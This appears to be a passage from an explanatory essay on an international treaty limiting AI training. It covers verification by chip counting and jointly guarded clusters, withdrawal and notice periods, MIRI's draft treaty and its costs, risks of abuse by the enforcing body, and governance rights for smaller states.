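American officials would worry that a Chinese inspector might steal a developer's model, which can be worth billions of dollars, and its training code, which would be valuable to a rival state. Chinese officials would not trust a monitoring device made in California. Baker and colleagues propose using devices that both sides have examined and small computer clusters that both sides guard. Software on the clusters would check the secret material and report only whether it follows the rules. Nobody has yet built and thoroughly tested such a system for AI on this scale.

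For now, states have to choose between keeping their models secret and letting inspectors examine them in detail. Inspectors can count chips and read power meters without seeing a model, which is enough to estimate the largest amount of training a site could have done. But they can't tell from this whether a model helps people make biological weapons. An early agreement could therefore begin with inspecting chips, while developers continued to show their models to national institutes they trusted.

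The sovereignty objection is partly about being unable to leave a treaty. Under international treaty law, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends that a limit on AI last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe further development. The limit could then rise when those conditions were met.

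Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If the departing state had 30,000 chips ready, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations 96 days after the notice expired, so the others would have about seven months from the date of notice to react. If it had 100,000 chips, they would have only about five. A longer notice period would be safer for the remaining members, but fewer states might join. No notice period helps if a state leaves without notice, so members would also need to know how many chips the others had.

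A limit on training would also deprive people of future benefits. MIRI's draft allows existing models and encourages specialised AI, so the hospital in country C could probably keep its scan-reading product and buy a better one later. It might never get a much more capable general model that could help find new treatments. MIRI's researchers accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. If they are right about the risk, a delay of several years is a small loss by comparison. Someone who thinks the risk is closer to one in a million would reasonably refuse to give up decades of medical progress, and the evidence can't yet settle that disagreement. A rule that required testing but allowed training to continue would mean giving up much less, so people with very different views of the risk could support it.

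An authority with the power to stop dangerous training could also stop a competitor's harmless work, or help a government spy on its researchers. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan creates opportunities for such abuse, but argue that uncontrolled development is worse because between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon and its developers can control it. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action against a data centre, and having inspectors watch only projects that use thousands of chips for months. As algorithms improve, however, inspectors would have to watch smaller projects to keep the same AI abilities under control.

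Governments would also have to decide who runs the body. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and other influential states might join later. This arrangement would make quick decisions easier and give both powers a reason to take part. But country C would have two foreign governments deciding which models anyone could train. C would need at least the right to see the inspectors' main findings and to appeal if the council cut off its access to chips. Its best chance of getting those rights would be before the treaty was signed, while the two powers still wanted its signature.
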